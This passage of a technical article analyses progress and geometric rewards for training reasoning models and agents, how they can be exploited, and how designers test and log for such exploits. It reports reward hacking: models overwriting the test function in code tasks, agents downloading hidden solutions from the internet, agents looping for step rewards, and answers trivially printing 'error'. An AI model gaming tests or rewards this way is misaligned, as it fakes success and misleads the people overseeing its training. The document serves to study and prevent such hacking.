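r + λ₁ × direction score + λ₂ × path efficiency

where r is the reward for the final answer, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. GRPO then uses this total in place of r. Zhang and colleagues intend the direction score to discourage sudden leaps, and path efficiency to discourage wandering and loops.

They also warn that a very high cosine can be a bad sign, because a repetitive answer may keep making nearly the same move. But the published reward sets no upper limit on the cosine, so the reward is largest when the cosine is highest.

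### How StaRPO performed

Zhang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct and tested them on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH and AIME24) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond). They report the share of correct final answers and the share of answers in which no logical error was detected. CPPO, the closest competitor on correct answers, is a version of GRPO that discards the sampled answers with the least influence on training. These are the averages over the four benchmarks:

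| Method | 1.5B, correct | 1.5B, no logical error | 7B, correct | 7B, no logical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.5% | 29.1% | 45.5% | 44.4% |
| GRPO | 41.1% | 38.7% | 55.1% | 53.1% |
| CPPO | 44.9% | 41.1% | 56.8% | 54.1% |
| StaRPO | 45.3% | 44.9% | 57.7% | 57.4% |

StaRPO beats GRPO by 4.2 points with the small model and 2.6 with the large one, but it beats CPPO by only 0.4 and 0.9. AIME24 has 30 problems and counts for a quarter of the average, so one AIME problem changes the average by 0.8 points. The significance tests compare StaRPO with GRPO, not with CPPO.

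Two of the published averages for the 7B model also don't match the individual benchmark scores. The four scores average 55.9% for GRPO and 58.5% for StaRPO. With these averages, StaRPO's lead over GRPO is unchanged, but its lead over CPPO rises to about 1.75 points.

The method's lead is clearer for answers without logical errors, the result it was meant to improve, where it beats every competitor by more than 3 points. But an answer with fewer steps has fewer places for an error, so the comparison would be easier to interpret alongside the number of steps.

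In an ablation, the researchers trained the 1.5B model with one of the two scores removed and tested it on GSM8K and GPQA. Removing either score lowered both measures of accuracy. Removing the direction score caused a particularly large drop in answers without logical errors, so path efficiency was not responsible for most of the improvement in that measure.

### The Game of 24 test

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether unusual scores accompany errors. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. A model solved each puzzle in eight steps, and GPT-4o-mini labelled three kinds of error: drifting away from the goal, skipping necessary steps and repeating steps.

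The researchers then compared error rates between answers with unusual scores, meaning roughly the top or bottom 16%, and the rest. The table gives the p-values, where a small value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference:

| Error | Low direction score | High direction score | Low path efficiency (t-test) | Low path efficiency (Mann–Whitney) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.136 |
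| Leap | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Repetition | 0.216 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.038 |

Ten of the twelve values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. Running twelve tests makes a false positive more likely, so a strict correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Only the link between leaps and high direction scores would then pass. This correction is probably too strict, because the tests overlap. The p-values do not measure how much more common the errors were.

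All three kinds of error came with a high direction score, yet the training reward increases with that score. Every answer in the test had eight steps, so the test could not show whether the scores depend on the number of steps, which the model can change during training.

### Why fewer steps can earn more

A two-step answer is a path with only one move, so its path efficiency is almost exactly 1 whatever the steps contain, and a one-step answer scores 0.

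Longer answers usually score less. Suppose the steps of an answer scatter at random around one point, perhaps because they all concern the same problem. In thousands of dimensions, any two such points are almost the same distance apart, since the squared distance is a sum of thousands of small contributions whose random variations largely cancel. If that distance is s, the net displacement is about s and the path length about (K − 1)s, so

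path efficiency ≈ 1/(K − 1)

If the steps instead form a random walk, with each move independent of the last, the moves are almost at right angles and the score is about 1/√(K − 1). The table compares these two cases with a straight path:

| Number of steps | Scattered points | Random walk | Straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
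| 8 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Average cosine, with at least three steps | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Real reasoning seems to be closer to a random walk or scattered points than to a straight line. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured turns between the hidden states at the ends of sentences. Its figures imply an average cosine of about −0.17 in useful reasoning, which is between the values for a random walk and for scattered points. Hidden states averaged over whole steps might behave differently, but if they are similar, a model could raise its path efficiency several-fold by merging eight steps into two.

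GRPO can make this incentive very strong. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong, and seven have eight scattered steps each while the other has two. The two-step answer receives an advantage of about 2.6, the same as plain GRPO would give the only correct answer in a group of eight. Reducing both weights by the same factor would not help, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards.

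The weights matter when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If the score counted only correctness and path efficiency, a wrong two-step answer would outscore a correct answer with eight scattered steps if λ₂ were above about 1.2. Zhang and colleagues do not report the weights.

This exploit is inferred from the formula rather than observed. Zhang and colleagues report neither the length of the answers after training nor the number of steps, so their results cannot show whether it happened. Accuracy improved, so the models did not simply give up reasoning, but they could have combined some steps and still become more accurate.

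Path efficiency can also miss the simplest kind of loop in text, where a model keeps repeating its last step in the same words. The point hardly moves, so the score stays close to 1. The score does drop when a model goes back and forth between two ideas, because each move adds to the path length. Eight alternating steps score 0.14.

### Making the reward depend on the answer

A reward for short answers has the same weakness as a reward for few steps. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares an additive reward, R + λS, with a multiplicative one, R × S, where R is the task reward and S is higher for shorter answers.

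With the additive version, a model can get more reward by giving a shorter answer, even if the answer is wrong. For every λ that Li and colleagues tried, answers quickly became shorter and task performance fell. With the multiplicative version, a wrong answer gets no reward, however short it is. Task performance kept improving with this version.

On the MATH500 benchmark, the full multiplicative method raised accuracy from GRPO's 87.2% to 88.7% and cut the average answer from 5,788 tokens to 2,405. *AURAL* (2026), which trains models that process speech, multiplies its length term by answer quality for the same reason.

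StaRPO could use the reward r × (1 + λ × shape score), which gives wrong answers zero reward. But the shape score would then no longer separate better from worse attempts when every answer is wrong, which was one of the reasons for adding it.

The change also would not keep correct answers from becoming too short. In the same comparison, an earlier method that penalized length only in correct answers reduced accuracy on MATH500 to 60.5%, with an average of 1,265 tokens. Among correct answers, the one with the best shape would still score highest, even when the extra steps in another answer would have helped on a harder problem.

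### Geometry as an error detector

A program can also use geometry to judge finished reasoning without rewarding the model for it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, call their detector TRACED. It measures progress as

M = net displacement / number of tokens

and combines M with the average curvature of the path, which is high when the path turns sharply. Because it divides by the number of tokens instead of the path length, an answer that repeats itself in one place loses points. The detector learns from labelled examples which values of the two measures are typical of correct and incorrect reasoning.

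Jiang and colleagues tested it with four models on six benchmarks. They report the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. A natural rival is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only the hidden state of the last token. TRACED beat the probe in 22 of the 24 comparisons, though by less than 0.01 in six of them. With DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the results were:

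| Benchmark | TRACED | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.830 | 0.759 |
| TheoremQA | 0.873 | 0.844 |
| Social IQA | 0.754 | 0.710 |
| GSM8K | 0.806 | 0.800 |
| MATH | 0.749 | 0.747 |
| Fables | 0.719 | 0.718 |

These scores are well above chance but leave many errors undetected. On GSM8K, a threshold that accepted 95% of this model's correct answers also accepted 65% of the wrong ones.

Text length also affects TRACED. Jiang and colleagues found that net displacement grew roughly as the number of tokens to the power 0.82 in correct reasoning and 0.53 in incorrect reasoning. A random walk would give 0.5. Since M divides displacement by the number of tokens, quadrupling the length lowers M by about 22% in correct reasoning and 48% in incorrect reasoning. Even among correct answers, shorter ones therefore tend to score better.

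Failing to correct for length can reverse a conclusion about straightness, because hard problems lead to longer answers and longer paths are usually less straight. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* found that, for reasoning models on competitive programming, the correlation between difficulty and straightness was −0.73 before correcting for length and +0.41 after. The uncorrected figure suggests that models wander more on harder problems, but the corrected figure shows that harder problems tended to have straighter paths than their length would predict. The corrected correlation was +0.26 for logic puzzles and close to zero for mathematics.

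In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used geometry to decide when to switch on a model's thinking mode. They tested agents on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Their program recorded one hidden state per turn and computed the cosine between successive changes in that state. If the cosine fell below a threshold between −0.10 and −0.20, the program switched on thinking mode for that turn.

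Liang and colleagues report that success rose from 24.1% to 39.6%. The lower figure is for models that never used thinking mode, and the higher one takes the better of two geometric triggers in each of four settings. The averages for the individual policies show more clearly what geometry contributed:

| When the model thinks | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% | 104,800 |
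| First two turns only | 34.9% | 99,500 |
| Every turn | 35.3% | 104,100 |
| First two turns, then when the path reverses | 39.4% | 91,900 |

Most of the improvement came from thinking on the first two turns, before the program had enough data to compute a cosine. Geometry added another 4.5 points and saved tokens. The program did not train the model on this signal, so training did not reward the model for disguising a reversal.

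### Why a good predictor may be a poor reward

Suppose half of a model's answers have a high geometric score and 80% of those are correct, while only 40% of the low-scoring answers are. The score then helps predict whether an answer is correct. If the model learns to write every answer so that it scores highly, but its conclusions stay the same, 60% of the high-scoring answers will be correct, which is the model's overall accuracy. A high score then no longer indicates that an answer is more likely to be correct.

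This can happen because the shape of the path need not affect whether the answer is right. A hard problem may cause both a winding path and a wrong answer, and straightening the path would not make the problem easier. Researchers measured the original correlation on a model that had not been rewarded for the shape of its path, so the correlation may not hold once training rewards that shape.

Jiang and colleagues sorted hidden states into exploration, reflection and certainty according to whether they favoured words such as "alternatively", "wait" or "therefore". Exploration led back to reflection, a pattern they call a "hesitation loop", with probability 0.37 in wrong answers and 0.25 in correct ones. These returns had the highest curvature. A model penalized for curvature could learn to avoid the loop by reasoning better, but it could also learn to stop checking its work and write "therefore"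 after an unsupported claim.

Even a valid predictor may contribute little to GRPO. It can achieve a good AUROC partly by telling easy questions from hard ones, because models answer easy questions correctly more often. That ability doesn't help within a GRPO group, where every answer is to the same question.

Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, predicted correctness on 86 mathematics problems from the first fifth of each answer, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.88. Their measures included the path's position as well as its movement, and they found that hard problems produced paths that spread through more dimensions. It would therefore be worth testing whether such a detector can distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question before using it in GRPO.

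Jiang and colleagues did try TRACED as a reward in a preliminary experiment. They added 0.1 times the difference between normalized progress and normalized curvature to the usual reward:

| Model and benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with TRACED |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 39.7% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 47.2% | 50.1% |

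Together with StaRPO's results, this is evidence that a geometric reward can help small models, at least for a limited amount of training. Neither paper reports whether the geometric score still distinguished right from wrong answers after training, so the score could have become less reliable even as the models improved.

*Right Makes Might* (2026) rewards correct answers for having similar hidden states at a particular position. Incorrect answers cannot earn this reward, but the method favours agreement between solutions and might discourage an unusual correct one.

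### Does turning back mark an error?

Several results suggest that reversals accompany failure. Liang and colleagues found that the average cosine between moves was lower in failed conversations than in successful ones for all six combinations of task and model. The differences ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, so the two groups overlapped. Failed conversations were also longer, so the researchers took one hidden state per turn instead of sampling the text continuously.

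Other evidence points the opposite way. He and colleagues studied 4,780 worked solutions that all reached the correct answer. A larger language model marked the sentences that came after the answer already had enough support and could be deleted. The retained reasoning turned slightly more than the deleted endings:

| Measure, per sentence | Retained reasoning | Deleted ending |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the move | 44.92 | 21.91 |
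| Movement towards the final state | 20.50 | 10.79 |
| Curvature (1 minus the cosine) | 1.17 | 1.09 |

The unnecessary endings stood out because they moved less. But measuring movement towards the final state is limited because that state is wherever the solution stopped, so a wrong solution can also move steadily towards its own conclusion.

Deleting the endings produced better training examples. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 41.1% on three mathematics benchmarks after training on one set of full solutions, and 49.3% when those solutions were shortened by a small model that had learned where to cut. Cutting the same amount at random lowered the average to 29.0%. Some of the later steps were therefore essential, and a rule that favours short reasoning would remove them. On the other set of solutions, however, the small model's cuts lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 81.4% to 80.4%.

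An example from He and colleagues shows how checking can fail. A driver travels 180 miles from home, turns round, and drives 15 miles and then 120 miles back. The correct distance from home is 45 miles. A model trained on full solutions added the distances and got 315. It then got 175 by another method and kept comparing the two answers until it ran out of tokens. It mostly rechecked the arithmetic, when it needed to reconsider the direction of travel.

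Revision can still be the only way to correct a mistake already in the text. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* tested reasoning models on programming problems and found that, in most of them, changes of strategy and expressions of uncertainty accompanied the link between greater difficulty and straighter paths, after correction for length. This is evidence against treating every "wait" as an error, though it does not show that revising caused the straighter paths.

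A designer can estimate how much a shape reward would discourage checking. If a check adds three scattered steps to a five-step answer, path efficiency falls from 0.25 to 0.14. With the shape reward weighted at 1, the check increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 11 percentage points. A model that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, so even a perfect check would lower its expected reward if the weight were above about 0.47. These figures apply before GRPO rescales the rewards.

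Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a reversal as a signal to think more. The program can respond to possible trouble without training the model not to turn back.

### Choosing the space

The straightness index depends on how much weight each coordinate gets, though not on the unit of length, so the same text can trace a straight path in one space and a winding path in another.

In the raw hidden states, a few coordinates with large values can dominate the distances. Suppose the content of an answer advances 1 unit in the same direction at each of ten moves, while another coordinate alternates between 0 and 10 for reasons unrelated to the argument. The net displacement is 10, but the path length is about 100, so the path efficiency is 0.10. If the program rescales the unrelated coordinate to alternate between 0 and 1, the path efficiency rises to 0.71. Without that coordinate,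 it would be 1.

Whitening rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. This prevents a few large coordinates from dominating, but it also amplifies directions that contain mostly noise. Estimating the variation accurately takes many examples when there are thousands of dimensions.

Jiang and colleagues instead weight each direction by its effect on the model's choice of words. If W is the matrix that converts a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, the length of a move v is

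‖Wv‖

A change that hardly affects the scores then counts as a small move. But the measure doesn't track changes in prediction perfectly, because adding the same amount to every score counts as movement even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The measure also concerns the next token, so a change of wording can count as movement even when the argument hasn't changed.

TRACED then keeps only the eight directions that best separate reasoning labelled correct from reasoning labelled incorrect. With DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of detection, from 0.813 to 0.828 on GSM8K and from 0.624 to 0.661 on GPQA. The directions come from a particular model's hidden states, so they may become less informative as training changes those states.

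TRACED's measures also depend on scale. Doubling the length of every move doubles M and halves the curvature, even though the path keeps the same shape. If the hidden states come from the model being trained, the model could raise its score by changing how it represents text. A designer can prevent this by passing every answer through a separate copy of the model with fixed weights, so that the model being trained can influence the score only through the text it writes.

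### Who decides where a step ends

If a program starts a new step at every blank line, the model can merge two steps by leaving the line out. If the program splits at full stops, the model can merge steps by writing longer sentences. Either change can improve the model's path efficiency without changing its argument. Averaging over a step also hides what happens inside it, so a model could go through a complete loop in a single paragraph and the loop would be almost invisible in the path.

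The program can set the boundaries itself, for example by recording a hidden state every ten tokens, as *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* does. The model can then no longer hide a detour by changing the layout, but it can still raise its score by writing less. Correcting for length reduces that advantage, as long as the designer updates the correction as the model's answers change.

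Another option is to divide every answer into the same number of blocks. With eight blocks, scattered points score about 0.14 whether the answer has 200 tokens or 2,000. This removes the direct reward for using fewer steps and makes training more like the Game of 24 test. Very short answers would need a separate rule, because a block of only a few tokens gives an unreliable average.

Even with fixed blocks, a model could score close to 1 by restating the question for the first half of an answer and repeating an unsupported conclusion for the second. Most of the points would lie in two tight groups, so the path would consist mainly of one large move. A model could also score well by drifting steadily away from the question in a straight line. Where the program can check answers, the change in the chance of success, which SHAPE uses, measures progress more directly. Detecting exact repeats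 of tool calls, which DeLoop targets, does not require geometry.

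## Testing a progress reward before and during training

A designer can find many exploits before training by writing out a few paths by hand and calculating the reward for each. If a path that fails the task earns more than one that completes it, the reward needs to be fixed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to published rewards for self-driving cars, comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards that could be scored gave the crash the higher total.

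### Eight paths and four rewards

Suppose an agent starts 1,000 metres from its goal in an open field and moves 1 metre per step. The episode ends when it arrives, when it stops, or after 6,000 steps. Arriving earns 100 points, there is no discounting, and the designer is considering four additions:

- **Gain-only progress:** 1 point per metre of approach, with no deduction for retreat.
- **Windowed straightness:** after each step, the value of S over the last 50 metres, or over the whole path if it is shorter.
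- **Success-gated path efficiency:** 100 × SPL at the end, which is 0 unless the agent arrives.
- **Potential-based shaping:** the change in a potential equal to the metres gained towards the goal. The potential is 0 once the episode ends, for whatever reason.

The needed detour goes round a wall that makes the shortest route 1,250 metres, with one corner. The other paths are in the open field. The table gives total points, including the 100 for arriving, with failed paths that beat the direct ride in bold:

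| Path | Gain-only | Windowed straightness | Gated efficiency | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ride | 1,100 | 1,100 | 200 | 100 |
| Needed detour | 1,100 | 1,343 | 200 | 100 |
| Small loop, 50 m round | **1,910** | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Large loop, 300 m (six windows) round | **1,910** | **5,731** | 0 | 0 |
| Shuttle with 500 m legs | **3,000** | **5,725** | 0 | 0 |
| One step, then stop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
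| Straight away from the goal | 0 | **6,000** | 0 | 0 |
| Jitter, 1 m forward and 1 m back | **3,000** | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Gain-only progress makes all the repeated movements profitable. As with the circling bicycle, the size of the loop doesn't affect the total.

Windowed straightness removes the gain from the small loop and the jitter, but not from the large loop or the shuttle. Riding away from the goal earns the most reward. Windowed straightness also favours long routes. Without the wall, the 1,250-metre ride would waste time but still earn more than the direct ride. Gated efficiency would lower the 1,250-metre ride's score from 200 to 180.

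The designer could instead give 100 times the average straightness, once, at the end. The direct ride would then earn 200 points, the ride away 100 and the large loop 96, so neither failed path would outscore the direct ride. But stopping after one step would also earn 100. If an agent's attempts average 0.9 for straightness, trying for the goal would earn more on average than stopping after one step only when the agent's chance of arriving is above 10%.

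Gated efficiency and potential-based shaping both pass, though only shaping gives feedback to a beginner that has yet to arrive.

The designer should repeat the test with the discount factor used in training. At γ = 0.999, the shuttle earns 621 points under gain-only progress and the direct ride earns 669, so none of these failed paths earns more than the direct ride. At γ = 0.9999, the shuttle again earns more than the direct ride, 2,312 points to 1,042.

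### Adding a crash

None of the eight paths includes a crash. If a crash ends the episode without a penalty, riding 500 metres and crashing earns 500 points under gain-only progress, while staying parked earns nothing. Potential-based shaping gives 0 to both, so the task reward needs a penalty for crashing.

Knox and colleagues also describe a way to set its size. They find the chance of success, p, at which a risky trip is worth exactly as much as staying put:

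value of staying = p × value of success + (1 − p) × value of a crash

If arriving earns 100 points, staying put earns 0 and crashing loses 100, the trip is worthwhile when the chance of arriving is above 50%. Raising that threshold to 99% requires a crash penalty of 9,900 points. Under even the strictest of the nine driving rewards, a trip would still have been worthwhile with about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17.

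### Why one summary number can mislead

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, condense this kind of comparison into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of paths with the ranking that a reward produces:

coefficient = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. If the designer ranks the two successful paths equal first and the six failures equal last, the coefficient is −0.23 for gain-only progress, 0 for windowed straightness and 1 for the other two rewards.

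In one study, 11 practitioners picked the better of two rewards 65% of the time from the formulas alone, and 93% of the time when they also had the coefficient. In the study's small grid world, coefficients from 12 varied paths closely tracked those from 1,200. A set of similar paths would be less informative, because they might all miss the region where the reward goes wrong.

However, the coefficient averages over pairs, so a reward can score well and still contain an error that an agent can exploit. In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, a reward scores 0.67 because it ranks five of six pairs correctly, but it ranks a trip with a 10% chance of a crash above staying parked. A designer should therefore reject any reward that ranks a serious failure above success, however high the coefficient.

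Averaging over steps is also risky. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) compares successful and failed paths by their average reward per step, to reduce the effect of path length. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) also uses averages when it discards unpromising rewards for a racing game before training. But a looping exploit collects more total reward by running longer. Gain-only progress gives the direct ride 1.10 points per step, the shuttle 0.50 and the loops 0.32, so the averages would make the faulty reward look sound.

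### Varying the window, sampling interval and noise

The designer should next recalculate the scores for every plausible setting, and reject or repair any reward whose ranking changes. For windowed straightness, different windows give these totals:

| Window | Direct ride | Large loop | Shuttle | Straight away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1,100 | 5,731 | 5,725 | 6,000 |
| 100 m | 1,100 | 4,973 | 5,450 | 6,000 |
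| 200 m | 1,100 | 2,555 | 4,900 | 6,000 |
| 300 m | 1,100 | 176 | 4,350 | 6,000 |
| 400 m | 1,100 | 1,347 | 3,800 | 6,000 |

With a 300-metre window, the large loop scores less than the direct ride only because the window is exactly one lap long. With a 400-metre window, the loop scores more again, since the agent can collect a small score on each of thousands of steps. No window makes the shuttle or the ride away score less than the direct ride.

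A long sampling interval can make the test miss an exploit. With one reading every 50 metres, the small loop and the jitter earn nothing under gain-only progress, because the agent is in the same place at each reading. But an agent could still earn 1,910 points by riding laps of 100 metres. A designer who changes the interval should therefore change the scripted loops too.

Under gain-only progress, a motionless agent can also earn points from independent errors in its position readings. Across 6,000 readings, it earns more than the direct ride once the errors' standard deviation σ exceeds about 33 centimetres.

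Gated efficiency still puts every success above every failure, but it can rank the successes wrongly if the program calculates path length from position readings. If σ is 1 metre, a direct ride with readings 1 metre apart scores 150. A needlessly long 1,250-metre ride in the open field at twice the speed scores 162, because noise lengthens longer steps proportionally less. If the agent adds twenty 50-metre laps to a direct ride, readings every 50 metres can miss all of them, so the ride scores 200 instead of 150. Measuring distance at the wheels would fix both errors.

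Potential-based shaping gives the same totals at every sampling interval and noise level, as long as the program detects arrival correctly. If the program counts any reading within 5 metres of the goal as an arrival, and σ is 3 metres, an agent waiting 10 metres away has about a 3% chance at each reading of being wrongly counted as having arrived.

### What to log during training

Once training starts, the most important thing to record is true task success, measured separately from the reward. For code, passing the tests may not be enough to show success. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts from one model's training data. In 19.4% of them, the program passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a case that the task description covered. A success rate based on the same tests would have counted these attempts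 as solved.

For a moving agent, the designer should also log episode length, revisits, speed, distance to the goal, and straightness over several windows. One way to count revisits is to divide the area into cells and record each return to a cell the agent has left. In all the exploits below, reward rises while true success stays low:

| Exploit | Episode length | Revisits | Straightness | Other signs |
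|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loop | At the limit | Frequent | Low once the window covers a lap | Steady speed |
| Large loop | At the limit | At long, regular intervals | High in short windows, low in long ones | Distance to the goal rises and falls |
| Shuttle | At the limit | Same places, in opposite directions | High average, but a minimum of 0 | Sudden reversals |
| Stopping early | Very short | None | Close to 1 | Hardly any distance travelled |
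| Riding away | At the limit | None | Close to 1 in every window | Distance to the goal keeps growing |
| Jitter | At the limit | Almost constant | Close to 0 | If the wheels are still, the movement is sensor noise |
| Outrunning the sensor | Varies | Often missing from the record | Rises with speed | Wheel distance exceeds recorded distance |
| Waiting near the goal | At the limit | Few, because the agent stays put | Undefined while still | Speed drops to 0 close to the goal |

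An agent that has not yet learned the task may also run to the limit, and searching or patrolling can require revisits. Knox and colleagues suggest checking a suspected exploit by changing the recorded path just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then scoring both versions. If cutting out a loop lowers the total reward, the agent was gaining reward from the loop. Without discounting, the difference between the two totals is the cycle sum.

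The distribution of scores can also reveal a flaw in the reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of language model agents, describes a task in which agents had to build an interpreter for a programming language. Printing "error" for every test program earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. The recommended check is to score trivial policies, such as doing nothing or always giving the same answer, and make sure they earn about zero.

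### Diagnosing rewards written by language models

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested whether a language model could use training logs to repair its own reward functions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote reward functions for nine MiniGrid puzzles and four simulated robot tasks. The researchers trained agents with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm, usually with 10 random seeds per condition.

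In the refined version, an agent first trained for a trial of 500 episodes in MiniGrid. A program checked the results for signs of trouble, and the language model revised the reward, up to three times. A new agent then trained for 3,000 episodes with the final reward.

In the first attempts, the model commonly made mistakes about the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for actions. The other common fault was "reward flooding", in which small rewards on every step added up to more than the reward for finishing. In DoorKey-8×8, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, one reward gave 0.02 points for each step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting these points and completed the task only about 5% of the time. Less often, the rewards were too small to guide the agent.

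Refinement helped greatly on two of the puzzles. The last two columns give control conditions in which the model revised its reward with less information:

| Task | No added reward | First attempt | Full refinement | Results only | Results and a general list of faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 68.6% | 87.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 11.5% | 70.7% |

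The general list accounts for much of the improvement, particularly in KeyCorridor. The evidence that specific warnings added anything is weak, because the differences between the last column and full refinement were not statistically significant.

A stricter comparison put the list and a complete description of the environment in the first prompt. Across three language models and the same two puzzles, refinement then changed success by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Writing two rewards, choosing the better one and revising it twice did about as well as diagnosis. So it makes sense to check for known faults before the first training run.

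In one DoorKey run, the first reward gave the agent 0.01 points for every step it held the key without opening the door. The success rate in the short trial was 29%. After three revisions, the reward had one-time bonuses for picking up the key and opening the door, plus a penalty for stagnation. The final agent succeeded in 99% of episodes.

The automatic checks also made mistakes. One flagged possible cheating when the average reward was above 0.5 and success was below 20%. Turning it off raised KeyCorridor success from 71% to 100% in a test with only three seeds. In the simulated running tasks, which have no success signal, the program recorded success as 0 and raised the alarm every time, so the language model removed useful parts of the reward. A program should log a missing success measure as missing, not as zero.

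Some tasks need no added reward. In LavaGap, a puzzle about avoiding lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without an added reward, 38.2% with the first version of one, and 54.4% with the refined version. A designer should always train one agent on the task reward alone for comparison.

### Partial credit for code

Rewarding progress also does little to close a loophole elsewhere. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its answer. They compared a sparse reward, which required the program to pass every test, with a dense one that gave partial credit for each test passed.

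Cheating took over slightly later with the dense reward, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the final rates were almost the same. The models discovered the cheat no later, but training reinforced it more slowly because partial credit raised the average reward in each GRPO group, so the first cheating answers exceeded that average by less.

The dense reward also caused a failure that did not occur with the sparse one. In two runs, answers suddenly grew longer until they all reached the length limit. Training had reinforced some long, meaningless answers because they scored better than partly correct ones in the same group. Logging answer length would reveal this quickly.

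### What a passed test does not show

A reward that passes has been tested only on the paths the designer thought of. Dharna and colleagues' collection contains 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers who built them, so an agent may well find a path that nobody scripted. A planning algorithm can search a small version of the world for the highest-scoring path, which makes the test depend less on the designer's imagination. But it can't find exploits that depend on details missing from the small version.

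*Avalon-M1* illustrates how much an inspection can miss. The developers audited their environments before training, then checked them again every one to three days during the run and made 305 fixes. They concluded that "the policy is the most thorough auditor". After they removed the solutions from the project's version history in one set of coding tasks, agents began downloading them from the internet. In one audit, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded solutions, and these scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

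*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another language model, describes a similar routine. Before training, the developers had agents look for ways to cheat, and they continued to audit attempts during training. When a grader confirmed that an attempt had cheated, the program set its reward to zero before updating the model. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, although this figure excludes any cheating the grader missed.

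When an audit finds a new exploit, the designer can add it to the scripted paths and rerun the whole test after every fix, because fixing one exploit may let another yield a net gain in reward.
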